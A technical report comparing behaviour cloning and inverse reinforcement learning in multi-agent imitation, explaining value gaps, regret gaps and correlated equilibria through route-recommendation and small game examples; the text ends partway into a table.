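# Behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and the regret gap in multi-agent imitation

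## Imitating agents who may deviate: the setting and the measures

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of an expert, without being told the expert's goals. In the multi-agent form, the recordings show several agents who act at once and affect one another, and the program has to learn behaviour for the whole group. Two methods are standard. Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as situations paired with the right action, and fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for rewards (numerical scores for each step) that rate the expert above the learner, and trains the learner to score as well as the expert.

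For a single agent, inverse reinforcement learning has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning on long tasks. In a group, however, the members may have their own reasons to depart from the behaviour that the program has learned for them. To find out whether inverse reinforcement learning leaves them with weaker reasons to depart than cloning does, we first need a way to measure those reasons.

### Drivers who can ignore their directions

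Tang, Fang and colleagues use the example of a navigation service that recommends a route to each driver in a road network in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024). The developers have logs of an earlier version that coordinated traffic well and want a new version to do the same, but they do not know what the drivers want. An observer can measure a route's travel time, length and number of intersections, but as Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell point out in *Computational Rationalization* (2018), a driver's satisfaction with these depends on preferences the observer cannot see. Some drivers follow every recommendation, but others follow one only while no other road looks better to them. A busy driver sent the long way round may well take a different road.

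Planners face the same problem in evacuations. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models an emergency manager who can tell residents which road to take but cannot make them take it. Residents who decline fall back on a familiar road, and because familiar roads tend to meet in the same few corridors, their refusals can recreate the congestion the guidance was meant to prevent. In that model each traveller has one predictable fallback, and the planner learns from observed traffic how likely travellers are to use it. The theory of multi-agent imitation makes the harsher assumption that a driver may switch to whatever serves that driver best, so the designer has to prepare for the most tempting alternative.

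### The game, the recommendations and the deviations

A Markov game models several agents acting at the same time in a shared environment. At each step, every agent observes the current state and picks an action. The combination of actions determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the road network, a state could record the time and the position of every car, and an action could be the next road to take.

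The game has m agents, a set of states S and a set of actions A_i for each agent i. A joint action a = (a_1, …, a_m) lists one action per agent. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under a, and the reward r_i(s, a) lies between −1 and 1. The game lasts for a horizon of H steps. Some authors instead let the game run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Their results have 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

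A joint policy σ assigns to each state s a probability distribution σ(a | s) over joint actions. Tang and colleagues treat it as the rule of a mediator, such as the navigation service. In each state, the mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each agent its own part. The expert is also a joint policy, σ_E, and the demonstrations contain the states and joint actions that occurred while everyone obeyed σ_E. The return of agent i, J_i(σ), is its expected total reward over the episode when everyone obeys σ.

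The occupancy measure of a joint policy is the frequency with which each pair of state and joint action occurs, averaged over the episode:

ρ_σ(s, a) = (1/H) Σ_h P(s_h = s, a_h = a)

In discounted games the average over steps becomes (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a). Because rewards depend only on the state and the joint action, the return is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

J_i(σ) = H Σ_(s,a) ρ_σ(s, a) r_i(s, a)

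Two joint policies with the same occupancy measure therefore give every agent the same return, whatever the rewards are, as long as all agents follow them.

A deviation is a map φ from S × A_i to A_i that takes the state and agent i's recommended action and returns the action agent i actually plays. Obedience is the special case φ(s, a_i) = a_i. Agent i applies φ for the whole episode, and the other agents keep obeying σ in whatever states the deviation leads to. J_i(σ, φ) denotes agent i's return when it deviates by φ and the others obey.

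How much agent i can gain by deviating depends on the set Φ_i of deviations open to it. In a model close to the evacuation model of Guo and colleagues, this set would have two members, obeying the recommendation and taking the default route. At the other extreme, the complete set contains every map from states and recommendations to actions. Theoretical guarantees usually have to hold for the complete set, because a designer who does not know the drivers' preferences has little reason to rule out any deviation.

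The regret of a joint policy is the most that any single agent can gain by deviating from it:

R(σ) = max_i max_φ [ J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) ]

where the inner maximum runs over Φ_i. Regret is never negative, because obedience is always among the options and gains nothing. A joint policy with regret zero under the complete set of deviations is a correlated equilibrium, and one with regret at most ε is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium.

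A traffic light is the usual example of a correlated equilibrium, and Waugh and colleagues use it too. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, so each can infer what the other will do. The driver who sees green does best to go and the one who sees red does best to stop, so neither gains by disobeying. If each driver tossed a private coin instead, they would sometimes collide. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (2022) applies the concept to road networks, where the traffic flows form a correlated equilibrium if the drivers obey the recommendations they receive.

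Much of the literature gives up the mediator and lets agents act independently. The joint policy is then a product, σ(a | s) = σ_1(a_1 | s) × … × σ_m(a_m | s), and an agent's own action carries no news about anyone else's. A policy of agent i is a best response if no other policy earns agent i more while the rest keep theirs, and a Nash equilibrium is a product of mutual best responses. The Nash gap, which some authors call exploitability, measures the distance from one:

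NashGap(σ) = max_i [ max_σ′_i J_i(σ′_i, σ_−i) − J_i(σ) ]

Here σ_−i stands for the policies of everyone except i, and σ′_i ranges over all policies of agent i. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) give this definition in *Matching Multiple Experts* and describe it as a notion of maximal regret. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's reward is the other's loss, and they add the two players' possible gains instead of taking the larger. Their sum is therefore between one and two times the Nash gap above, a difference that affects little besides constants.

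### Two ways to fall short of the expert

If drivers always obeyed, a developer would only need to ask whether anyone is worse off under the new service than under the old. The value gap answers that:

ValueGap(σ) = max_i [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

The value gap extends the standard measure for one agent, which *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the imitation gap. When the value gap is zero or less, every agent does at least as well under the learner as under the expert, provided all agents obey.

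Once drivers can turn off, the developer also wants to know whether the new service gives them more cause to do so. The regret gap compares the two temptations:

RegretGap(σ) = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

Each regret takes its own maximum over agents, so the agent who gains most by deviating from the learner's recommendations may differ from the one who gains most by deviating from the expert's. The regret gap can be negative, which is desirable because it means the learner's policy is more stable than the one it imitated.

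The learner cannot evaluate either gap directly, because both depend on the unknown rewards r_i. The usual solution is to require a bound that holds for every reward function in some large class that includes the true ones. For regret, this requirement goes back to Waugh and colleagues, who required that a predicted joint strategy in a one-shot game have no more regret than the observed behaviour under any utility function linear in known features.

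### With one agent the two gaps are the same number

In single-agent imitation nobody needs the second measure, and Tang and colleagues prove why. Suppose there is one agent and its set of deviations is complete. A deviation can ignore the recommendation and play the best action in each state, so whatever policy the agent starts from, its best deviation earns the return of an optimal policy. (In a game with a fixed horizon the best action may depend on the time left, so the state should record the step.) Call that return J_max. Then

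R(σ) = J_max − J(σ) and R(σ_E) = J_max − J(σ_E)

and subtracting gives

R(σ) − R(σ_E) = J(σ_E) − J(σ)

The regret gap equals the value gap whether or not the expert is optimal, because J_max cancels. If the expert is optimal, its regret is zero, so the learner's regret equals the imitation gap. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this when presenting its measure for large populations, the Nash imitation gap, as a generalisation of the single-agent imitation gap.

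The proof needs a rich set of deviations. If agents could only obey, both regrets would be zero however badly the learner performed.

With two agents the cancellation fails, because there is no longer a single J_max. The best that agent 1 can achieve depends on what agent 2 does, and agent 2 follows the learner in one case and the expert in the other. Freihaut and colleagues write this dependence out for independent players. If player 2 plays action b in state s with probability ν(b | s), player 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem with transition probabilities

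P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Replace ν by an imitation of ν and player 1 has a different problem, with a different optimum. For any one agent i, the learner's regret minus the expert's is therefore the value gap for that agent plus a correction:

[ max_φ J_i(σ, φ) − max_φ J_i(σ_E, φ) ] + [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

With one agent the first bracket is zero. With more it can have either sign.

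A small game shows the difference. Two drivers want to meet. Each earns 2 if both go to the north depot, 1 if both go to the south depot, and nothing if they go to different depots. (The payoffs come from an example in Tang and colleagues; halving them would bring them into the range from −1 to 1.) The expert sends both drivers north and the learner sends both south, so the value gap is 1. Neither driver gains by deviating alone from either recommendation, so both regrets are zero and so is the regret gap. The learner's lower payoff adds no regret because the best a single driver can earn also drops from 2 to 1 when the other driver goes south. A lone agent choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1 would have had regret 1 for going south.

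A regret gap of zero under the true rewards does not imply that agents are as well off as before. Tang and colleagues show that it does imply this if the regret gap is zero for every reward function from states and joint actions to [−1, 1] and the deviations are complete. The opposite case, where the value gap is zero but the regret gap is not, is more dangerous for a developer whose drivers can leave the recommended route.

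### What a deviator gains, in three parts

To find where that error could come from, take one agent i and one deviation φ, and add and subtract the returns that the agent would have had under the expert, with the deviation and without it. This gives the decomposition on which most of the later analysis rests:

J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [ J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ) ] + [ J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E) ] + [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

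| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap under the deviation | J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ) | How much better the deviator does when the others follow the learner instead of the expert |
| Expert's own regret under φ | J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E) | What the same deviation would have gained against the expert |
| Ordinary value gap | J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) | What the agent loses when everyone obeys the learner instead of the expert |

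In the meeting game, let φ be "always go north". A deviator playing against the learner misses the other driver and earns 0, so the gain from deviating is 0 − 1 = −1. The value gap under the deviation is 0 − 2 = −2, the expert's regret under φ is 2 − 2 = 0, and the ordinary value gap is 2 − 1 = 1. These three terms sum to −1, the gain from deviating.

The expert's own regret is out of the learner's hands. It depends on the expert and the true rewards, and it is at most R(σ_E) for every agent and deviation. Taking maxima on both sides and moving R(σ_E) across leaves

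R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ max_i max_φ [ J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ) ] + max_i [ J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ]

If a learner keeps both terms on the right small, its regret gap is also small, but ordinary imitation provides evidence about only one of them.

Behaviour cloning compares the learner's actions with the expert's in the states of the demonstrations, where everyone obeyed. Inverse reinforcement learning gets extra information by running the learner's policy in the game or in a simulator, which reveals the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. But in the standard version everyone obeys there as well, and the learner is again compared with an obedient expert. Both comparisons therefore bear on the ordinary value gap.

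Measuring the value gap under the deviation requires knowing what the expert would have recommended to the remaining agents after one of them stopped following its recommendations. A simulator can send a deviator through the road network and record every state it reaches under the learner's policy, but it cannot record what the expert would have recommended in those states. The demonstrations show this only for the states that the expert happens to visit anyway.

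This is why the literature distinguishes two kinds of access to the expert. In non-interactive imitation, the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations, although it may also know the game's transitions. In interactive imitation, the learner can play a policy that leads to a state it chooses and ask what the expert would do there. Queries in the states that deviators reach provide direct evidence about the value gap under the deviation.

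### From a small regret gap to an approximate equilibrium

The regret gap is relative to the expert, so its worth depends on how stable the expert is. Suppose the expert is a δ_1-approximate correlated equilibrium, so that R(σ_E) ≤ δ_1, and the learner's regret gap is at most δ_2. Then

R(σ) = R(σ_E) + [ R(σ) − R(σ_E) ] ≤ δ_1 + δ_2

and the learner is a (δ_1 + δ_2)-approximate correlated equilibrium. If no driver could save more than two minutes by ignoring the old service, and the regret gap of the new one is at most three minutes, then no driver can save more than five by ignoring the new one.

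This one-line argument is why Tang and colleagues prefer the regret gap as an objective when agents are strategic. It has no equivalent for the value gap, which doesn't include deviations. For independent agents, Bergerault and colleagues also judge a learned policy by a measure that includes deviations, the Nash gap, arguing that the returns of players who follow the policy are not a sufficient guarantee once it has to operate among strategic players.

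The result does not establish which equilibrium the learner has reached. In the meeting game, the learner's policy is an exact equilibrium, but both drivers would prefer the expert's policy. A developer who cares about the drivers' welfare as well as their obedience has to track both gaps.

### Two meanings of "recovering the reward"

Inverse reinforcement learning is named for working backwards from behaviour to the rewards behind it. In practice, the name covers two procedures with different outputs, so a claim about one is easily mistaken for a claim about the other.

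The first procedure uses rewards as a critic during training. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a game between a learner, which chooses a policy, and a discriminator, which chooses a reward function f. The discriminator picks the f on which expert and learner differ most, the learner adjusts its policy to do better on that f, and the two steps repeat until no f in the class separates them by much. If the class contains the agent's true reward, the learner must then earn nearly as much as the expert, even though the procedure doesn't identify which f is the true one. The procedure outputs a policy. The reward functions change from round to round, and none of them needs to resemble what the agents want.

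The second procedure aims at the rewards themselves. It asks under which rewards the observed joint policy would be an equilibrium, picks one candidate, and computes an equilibrium of the game which that candidate defines. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the collection of all candidates the feasible reward set. They illustrate it with two hunters who each choose between stag and hare, and whom an observer always sees choosing stag. The observation implies that neither hunter would earn more by switching to hare alone, which gives one inequality per hunter:

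R_1(stag, stag) ≥ R_1(hare, stag) and R_2(stag, stag) ≥ R_2(stag, hare)

Every other entry in the two reward tables is unconstrained. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to competitive games whose players make occasional errors. When more than one reward function fits the observed equilibrium, it constructs the whole set of those that do.

The two procedures need to be judged separately. When rewards are used as a critic, the resulting policy's regret gap can be compared directly with that of cloning, since both methods start from the same demonstrations and end with a joint policy. The comparison is less direct for an inferred reward. A reward function assigns scores even in states the expert never visited, so an equilibrium computed from it includes recommendations for what to do after a deviation, which the demonstrations lack. How much agents could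 gain under their true rewards by deviating from those recommendations depends on which candidate reward the procedure picked and which equilibrium it then computed.

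## Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning on joint policies

To apply either method to a group, the developer treats the group as a single agent whose action is the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_m) and runs the single-agent algorithm. Tang and colleagues call the results joint behaviour cloning and joint inverse reinforcement learning. This approach suits a mediator because one program already issues everyone's recommendations.

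### Cloning the joint action

The training data for joint behaviour cloning are pairs of a state and the joint action the expert recommended there. In the road network, one record might pair the positions of all cars at 8:05 with "car 1 takes the ring road, car 2 takes the bridge". The learner is a model that outputs a probability σ(a | s) for every joint action, and training minimises the log loss

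Σ_(s,a) log( 1 / σ(a | s) )

where the sum runs over the records. One round of training takes a batch of records, computes the probability that the model gives to each recorded joint action, and changes the model's parameters to raise those probabilities. A recorded action with probability 0.2 adds ln 5, about 1.6, to the loss, and one with probability 0.8 adds only about 0.2. Cloning needs nothing besides the records: no rewards, no simulator and no further access to the expert.

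Because the model predicts whole joint actions, it can learn how the agents' actions depend on each other. From records of a traffic light that favours each of two cars half of the time, a joint model can learn that one car goes exactly when the other stops. Two separate models, one per car, would each learn to go half of the time, and together they would send both cars into the junction in a quarter of cases. However, a joint model needs a large output, since five drivers with four roads each already have 1,024 joint actions.

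### Training against a changing reward

Joint inverse reinforcement learning uses rewards as a critic. The discriminator, or reward player, chooses f from a class F, and the learner, or policy player, trains a joint policy on it. Write J(σ, f) for the return of σ when f supplies the rewards. In round n, with policies σ_1, …, σ_n in hand, the reward player solves

max_(f in F) [ J(σ_E, f) − (1/n) Σ_k J(σ_k, f) ]

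with an added term that keeps f from changing abruptly between rounds. It estimates the expert's return by scoring the demonstrations with f, and the learner's by running the learned policies and scoring what happens. The policy player then does reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in the environment to raise a given reward, over joint actions with f as the reward. The outcome is σ_(n+1). After the last round the developer keeps the policy that does best on held-out data.

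Suppose the learner sends cars over the bridge in 30% of steps and the expert does so in 10%. A reward of −1 per crossing separates the two by 0.2 per step. The next policy, trained on that reward, may avoid the bridge altogether. The two policies then average 15%, much nearer to the expert, and some other difference may now better separate the learner from the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward step as training a classifier to tell expert trajectories from learner trajectories. The policy step usually adds a bonus for randomness because, as Swamy and colleagues point out, the best policy for f alone would shift rapidly as f changes.

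Besides the demonstrations, this procedure requires running joint policies many times in the game or an accurate simulator. It does not require the true rewards or further queries to the expert.

The version that Tang and colleagues analyse uses one reward class F for all agents. In every round, the policy player trains as if all drivers shared the reward f, although the real drivers may want different things. The guarantee still holds as long as F contains each driver's true reward r_i. The final f serves only as a critic and doesn't estimate any driver's utility. In the bridge example, it penalises crossings because the learner overused the bridge, even if every driver loves the bridge.

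### What a small error guarantees when everyone obeys

Tang and colleagues bound the value gap of both methods by applying the single-agent argument to each agent's reward in turn. Rewards per step lie in [−1, 1]. (What the same errors imply for regret is a separate question, which needs further assumptions.)

For cloning, let ε_h be the average total variation distance between expert and learner actions at step h, over the states the expert visits at that step. The cloning error ε_BC is the average of these, so they sum to H ε_BC. Now imagine running the expert and the learner side by side from the same starting state, with their random draws matched so that they pick the same joint action as often as possible. Total variation distance is exactly the smallest achievable probability of a mismatch. As long as they have agreed, both are in the same state, so the chance that they first part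 at step h is at most ε_h. The chance that they have parted by step h is at most ε_1 + … + ε_h, and from then on an agent loses at most 2 per step. Therefore

J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ≤ Σ_h 2(ε_1 + … + ε_h) ≤ 2 ε_BC H²

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so the value gap is O(ε_BC H²).

For inverse reinforcement learning the proof takes one line. The difference in agent i's return is H times the average difference in r_i per step. If r_i belongs to F, this is no more than the largest such difference over the whole class:

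J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ) ≤ H ε_IRL

Both derivations hold for any policy class, provided training has reached the stated error. Swamy and colleagues proved both rates for a single agent and constructed problems in which the loss grows at these rates, so a better proof cannot remove the extra factor of H from the cloning bound.

### A wrong turn in numbers

The original problem has a cliff from which the agent cannot climb back, but it can easily be restated with roads. Two vans start at a junction. If both take the main road, they earn 0 in every step. Any other joint action leads them into a dead end, and each van earns −1 in that step and every later one. The expert always chooses the main road. The learner gets the first junction wrong with probability p and copies the expert perfectly afterwards.

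The junction is only one of H steps, so the cloning error is p/H. The expected loss is pH. Holding the cloning error at 0.001 gives the following losses:

| Steps in the episode | Chance of the wrong turn | Expected loss with cloning error 0.001 | Largest loss with moment-matching error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the loss from cloning. The cloning error is averaged over all steps, so the junction counts for half as much in an episode twice as long. The same average error therefore allows a wrong turn twice as often, and each wrong turn affects twice as many steps.

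Practice in the environment exposes the mistake. With 100 steps and p = 0.1, a tenth of the learner's trial runs end in the dead end, while none of the demonstrations do. A reward of −1 for every step in the dead end therefore separates the learner from the expert by 0.1 per step, a hundred times the cloning error. Reinforcement learning on that reward attributes the penalty to the turn at the first junction and makes the wrong turn rarer. To reduce the moment-matching error to 0.001, the learner has to reduce p to 0.001, and the expected loss is then at most 0.1. This works without any demonstration of how to leave the dead end, because the learner only needs to see that the expert was never in it.

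### What it costs to get the error down

The table is somewhat unfair to cloning because the two methods' errors are on different scales. An error of 0.001 means a wrong turn in one run out of ten for cloning (at H = 100) and in one out of a thousand for inverse reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that where mistakes are irreversible, holding the moment-matching error constant can require a mistake probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/H. The bound H ε_IRL shows the benefit of a small error but not how hard it is to achieve.

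Part of that effort is search. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree-shaped problem in which every action leads to a new state. Cloning can learn each step separately, because the demonstrations supply the state at each level. Matching rewards requires optimising over whole paths, whose number is exponential in the horizon. That number grows faster with joint actions. Two vans with three roads each have nine joint actions, so over ten steps there are 90 separate choices but about 3.5 billion paths. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues build on an earlier remedy that starts training runs from states in the demonstrations instead of from the beginning. This cuts the required interaction exponentially when the learner can represent the expert, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state.

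Even a reward class that contains only the true reward does not guarantee that inverse reinforcement learning needs few interactions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of two-step problems with such a class and rewards in [0, 1]. Any algorithm still needs on the order of X/ε rounds of interaction to come within ε of the expert, where X is proportional to the number of states, even if it may ask the expert for actions along the way. The learner can tell from the reward which states are good but not which actions lead to them, and it has to find that out state by state. A road network has an enormous number of states, but this is a worst-case result, and real traffic has structure that a learner can exploit.

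### Cloning with the log loss

The cloning bound takes ε_BC as given. The older literature assumed that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, ε_BC stays about the same as episodes get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can fall with the log loss.

They assume that an agent's total reward over an episode lies between 0 and R, which means R = H if each step pays between 0 and 1. They also assume that the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert. If the expert is deterministic, then with n demonstrated episodes and probability at least 1 − δ,

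J(σ_E) − J(σ) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With R = H and a class of fixed size, this bound grows linearly in H. The older analysis, based on the number of wrong predictions instead of the log loss, gave a bound of H² log(|Π|/δ)/n up to constants.

The proof replaces errors per step with the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in an episode. Disagreement lowers the return by at most R. The two runs coincide until the first disagreement, so this probability is the same on the expert's states as on the learner's, and moving from training states to the learner's own states adds no error. The log loss controls this probability because its sum over an episode is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's choices. The estimate involves no rewards, so with several agents it holds for all of them at once.

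In the two-van example, p is the probability of disagreeing at least once. The result of Foster and colleagues implies that p shrinks like log|Π|/n, however long the episode is. The cloning error ε_BC = p/H therefore falls as H grows, and ε_BC H² equals pH, which is linear in H. The quadratic bound remains correct, but it is wrong to hold ε_BC fixed as H grows.

How much this helps depends on the expert and the policy class. These are the rates of Foster and colleagues for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, without constants and logarithmic factors in H and n:

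| Expert | Policy class | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Same parameters at every step | H log\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic | Separate parameters for each step | H² log(max_h \|Π_h\|) / n |
| Randomised, worst case | Same parameters at every step | H √(log\|Π\| / n) |
| Randomised, and no single action changes the expected return by more than μ | Same parameters at every step | μ √(H log\|Π\| / n) + H log\|Π\| / n |

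Suppose there are 1,000 candidate joint policies and 1,000 demonstrations, with H = 100 and δ = 0.05. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most about 8.5 out of a possible 100. If the learner instead picks a separate rule for each step, each from 1,000 candidates, the class has 1,000^100 members. The same formula then gives a bound above 500, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100.

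The randomised rows matter more for groups than for single agents because a mediator often has to randomise. The traffic light, for example, randomises whenever its colour is not part of the state. When the mediator randomises, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows with H² in the worst case, even for a small class with shared parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert does not help. The growth is linear only if the expert's individual random choices have little effect on what follows.

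Their 2024 experiments fit the theory. With total reward on a fixed scale, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss of a cloned policy for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. The loss did increase when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex policy.

None of this refutes the O(ε_IRL H) bound. The "online" methods that Foster and colleagues compare with cloning query the expert for actions during training, and they note that other work has improved the dependence on H by using known dynamics or practice without the expert. But one of their lower bounds does apply to inverse reinforcement learning. In a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below the order of H/n, even with known transitions and access to the expert. Cloning with the log loss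 already achieves that rate, so any large advantage of inverse reinforcement learning must come from richer policy classes or from experts that the learner cannot represent.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The second of these is common in practice. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of human drivers reading hand gestures at intersections, which a self-driving car may be unable to recognise. Such a learner cannot avoid every mistake, so it matters which ones it makes.

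Suppose the two vans can only choose between two imperfect policies. Policy A takes a wrong turn into a dead end at the first junction in 10% of episodes and is otherwise perfect. Policy B picks a slow lane in 1% of all steps, which reduces the reward by 1 each time and has no further effect. Over 100 steps, A has a cloning error of 0.001 and B has one of 0.01. Log loss also favours A, so behaviour cloning prefers A even though it loses 10 per episode on average and B loses only 1. More demonstrations cannot correct this choice, because A does predict the expert better. Trial runs reveal the dead end, and comparing average rewards then favours B, which loses 0.01 per step while A loses 0.1.

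The theory agrees with the example. If the best policy in the class mispredicts the expert at a rate ε_apx, Foster and colleagues find that cloning by counting wrong predictions can be left with a loss of order RH ε_apx however much data it gets. (With a stricter measure of misfit, computed on whole episodes, log-loss cloning keeps a bound without the extra H.) Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a bound for a learner that knows the transitions and compares occupancy measures. For rewards in [0, 1] and a finite class without the expert, its loss is at most

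(3/(1 − γ)) · min_σ Σ_(s,a) |ρ_σ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)|

plus a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which stands in for H, appears once instead of twice. As before, the distance is on a harsher scale than the cloning error, since it already includes the time spent in the dead end. The gain comes from choosing the right policy in the class.

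*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that predict a sequence one element at a time, as cloning does. It offers little hope that any efficient offline modification could substantially reduce the amplification of errors by a factor of order H in the worst case, and it leaves open whether interactive methods could. The argument for practising in the environment is strongest here. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues still need an additional condition on the policy class for their fast version, which starts its training runs from expert states, to avoid quadratic errors. A simulated humanoid trained this way, for example, may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there.

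### Simple rewards and simple policies

According to the newest results, when the learner can represent the expert, the choice between behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning depends on whether the expert's policy or a reward behind it is easier to describe. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses the version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the policy player receives its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Each reward then has exactly one best policy, the soft-optimal one. With unlimited data, inverse reinforcement learning over a class of rewards gives the same answer as maximum-likelihood fitting over the soft-optimal policies of those rewards. If the transitions are deterministic, this also holds for any finite dataset.

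The reverse direction shows how close the methods are. Given any policy p with positive probabilities, define the reward r(s, a) = λ log p(a | s). The soft-optimal value of a state at the last step is

λ log Σ_a exp( r(s, a)/λ ) = λ log Σ_a p(a | s) = 0

so the future adds nothing to any earlier decision, and the soft-optimal policy at every step is p itself. Log-loss cloning over a class of policies is therefore a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, with the logarithms of the policies as rewards.

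The two methods still differ in the number of parameters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with inverse reinforcement learning, the divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over episodes falls like d/n when rewards are bounded and linear in d known features, transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model. Cloning has the same rate when the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation. Computation aside, they recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a few reward parameters explain the expert but its policy is hard to write down, and cloning in the opposite case.

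Complex policies cause trouble for cloning, but this can be addressed without practice in the environment. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) presents SPOIL, which uses only demonstrations to fit value functions, which estimate the future return of each action. The amount of data it needs does not depend on the expert's policy class, provided the environment's value functions are linear in known features. In a test with a neural-network expert in such an environment, it did much better than cloning. Viano and colleagues trained learners of different sizes on four standard control tasks. Cloning did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's and got worse as the network shrank, while their value-based method still did well at the smallest width. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, that method queries the expert during training. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*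 (2026) argues for training on the learner's own trajectories when the expert's feedback is noisy, but this also requires expert labels.

The advice to prefer inverse reinforcement learning when a simple reward explains the expert is harder to apply to a group. The joint algorithm needs one reward that explains the whole group's behaviour, and the agents' separate utilities may not combine into one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the experts play the equilibrium, which is mutual defection, and the reward class contains only weighted sums of the two players' payoffs. If either payoff has a positive weight, some other joint action scores higher than mutual defection, so the weights that best reproduce the observed behaviour are negative. The learned policy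 would be correct, but its reward would imply that both players prefer lower payoffs.

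## Zero imitation error and large regret in states the expert never visits

The value-gap bounds hold as long as everyone follows the recommendations, but they don't cover what happens when someone deviates. If training goes perfectly, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's for every pair of state and joint action. The cloning error and the moment-matching error are then both zero, and no driver who follows the new service loses anything as long as the others follow it too.

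The learner and the expert can still be different policies. Write d_σ(s) for the frequency with which σ visits state s. The occupancy measure is this frequency times the probability of the joint action, so

σ(a | s) = ρ_σ(s, a) / d_σ(s)

wherever d_σ(s) is positive. Bergerault and colleagues prove that two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and act identically in all of them. In a state that neither policy visits, the right-hand side is 0/0, and the learner can recommend anything there without changing either error. An obedient group never finds out what the recommendation is, but a driver who turns off the route might.

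### A perfect copy with regret H − 2

Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to H even when the occupancy measures match exactly. Their example has two agents who always receive the same reward. Each has three actions, numbered 1 to 3, and (2, 1) means agent 1 plays action 2 and agent 2 plays action 1.

The game starts in state s_0. From there, the joint action (1, 1) leads to a lower road, where the reward is 0 for the rest of the episode, and (2, 1) leads to a side state s_1. The reward is also 0 in s_0 and s_1. If the agents play (2, 1) again in s_1, they reach an upper road, where both receive a reward of 1 in every remaining step. Agent 1 cannot reach the upper road as long as agent 2 plays 3 in s_1. The agents' actions have no effect once they are on either road.

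The expert recommends (1, 1) in s_0 and (3, 3) in s_1, while the learner recommends (1, 1) in both states. When the agents obey, they take the lower road under both policies and never visit s_1, so the occupancy measures are identical.

Now let agent 1 play 2 in both s_0 and s_1, whatever the recommendation. If agent 2 follows the learner, the agents play (2, 1) twice and reach the upper road in the third step, which leaves H − 2 steps that pay 1. If agent 2 follows the expert, it plays 3 in s_1, and agent 1 gains nothing from the detour. In fact no agent can gain by deviating alone from the expert, so the expert's regret is zero and the regret gap is H − 2. In the three-part decomposition, this deviation gives

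H − 2 = [ (H − 2) − 0 ] + [ 0 − 0 ] + [ 0 − 0 ]

The whole gain comes from the value gap under the deviation, about which the demonstrations contain no evidence. With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can have regret above 2H, so this regret is within a constant factor of the maximum. The learner is far from a correlated equilibrium, even though the expert is an exact one and the learner has zero imitation error.

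Bergerault and colleagues adapt the example to endless games with discounting, where the Nash gap grows like 1/(1 − γ). (Their version also pays the agents in s_1, which would give agent 1 a small reason to deviate even from the expert. Without that payment the gap is γ²/(1 − γ), which is of the same order.)

In this example the agents share their rewards, so agent 1's deviation also earns agent 2 an extra H − 2. The expert keeps the group in a poor equilibrium that neither agent can leave on its own, and the learner's mistake makes it possible to leave. A mediator who needs obedience has to count this as instability, even though nobody is worse off. The danger is easier to see when the agents' interests conflict.

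### An unguarded state

The following zero-sum game is an illustration invented for this report. It has two states, A and B, and starts in A.

| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Result |
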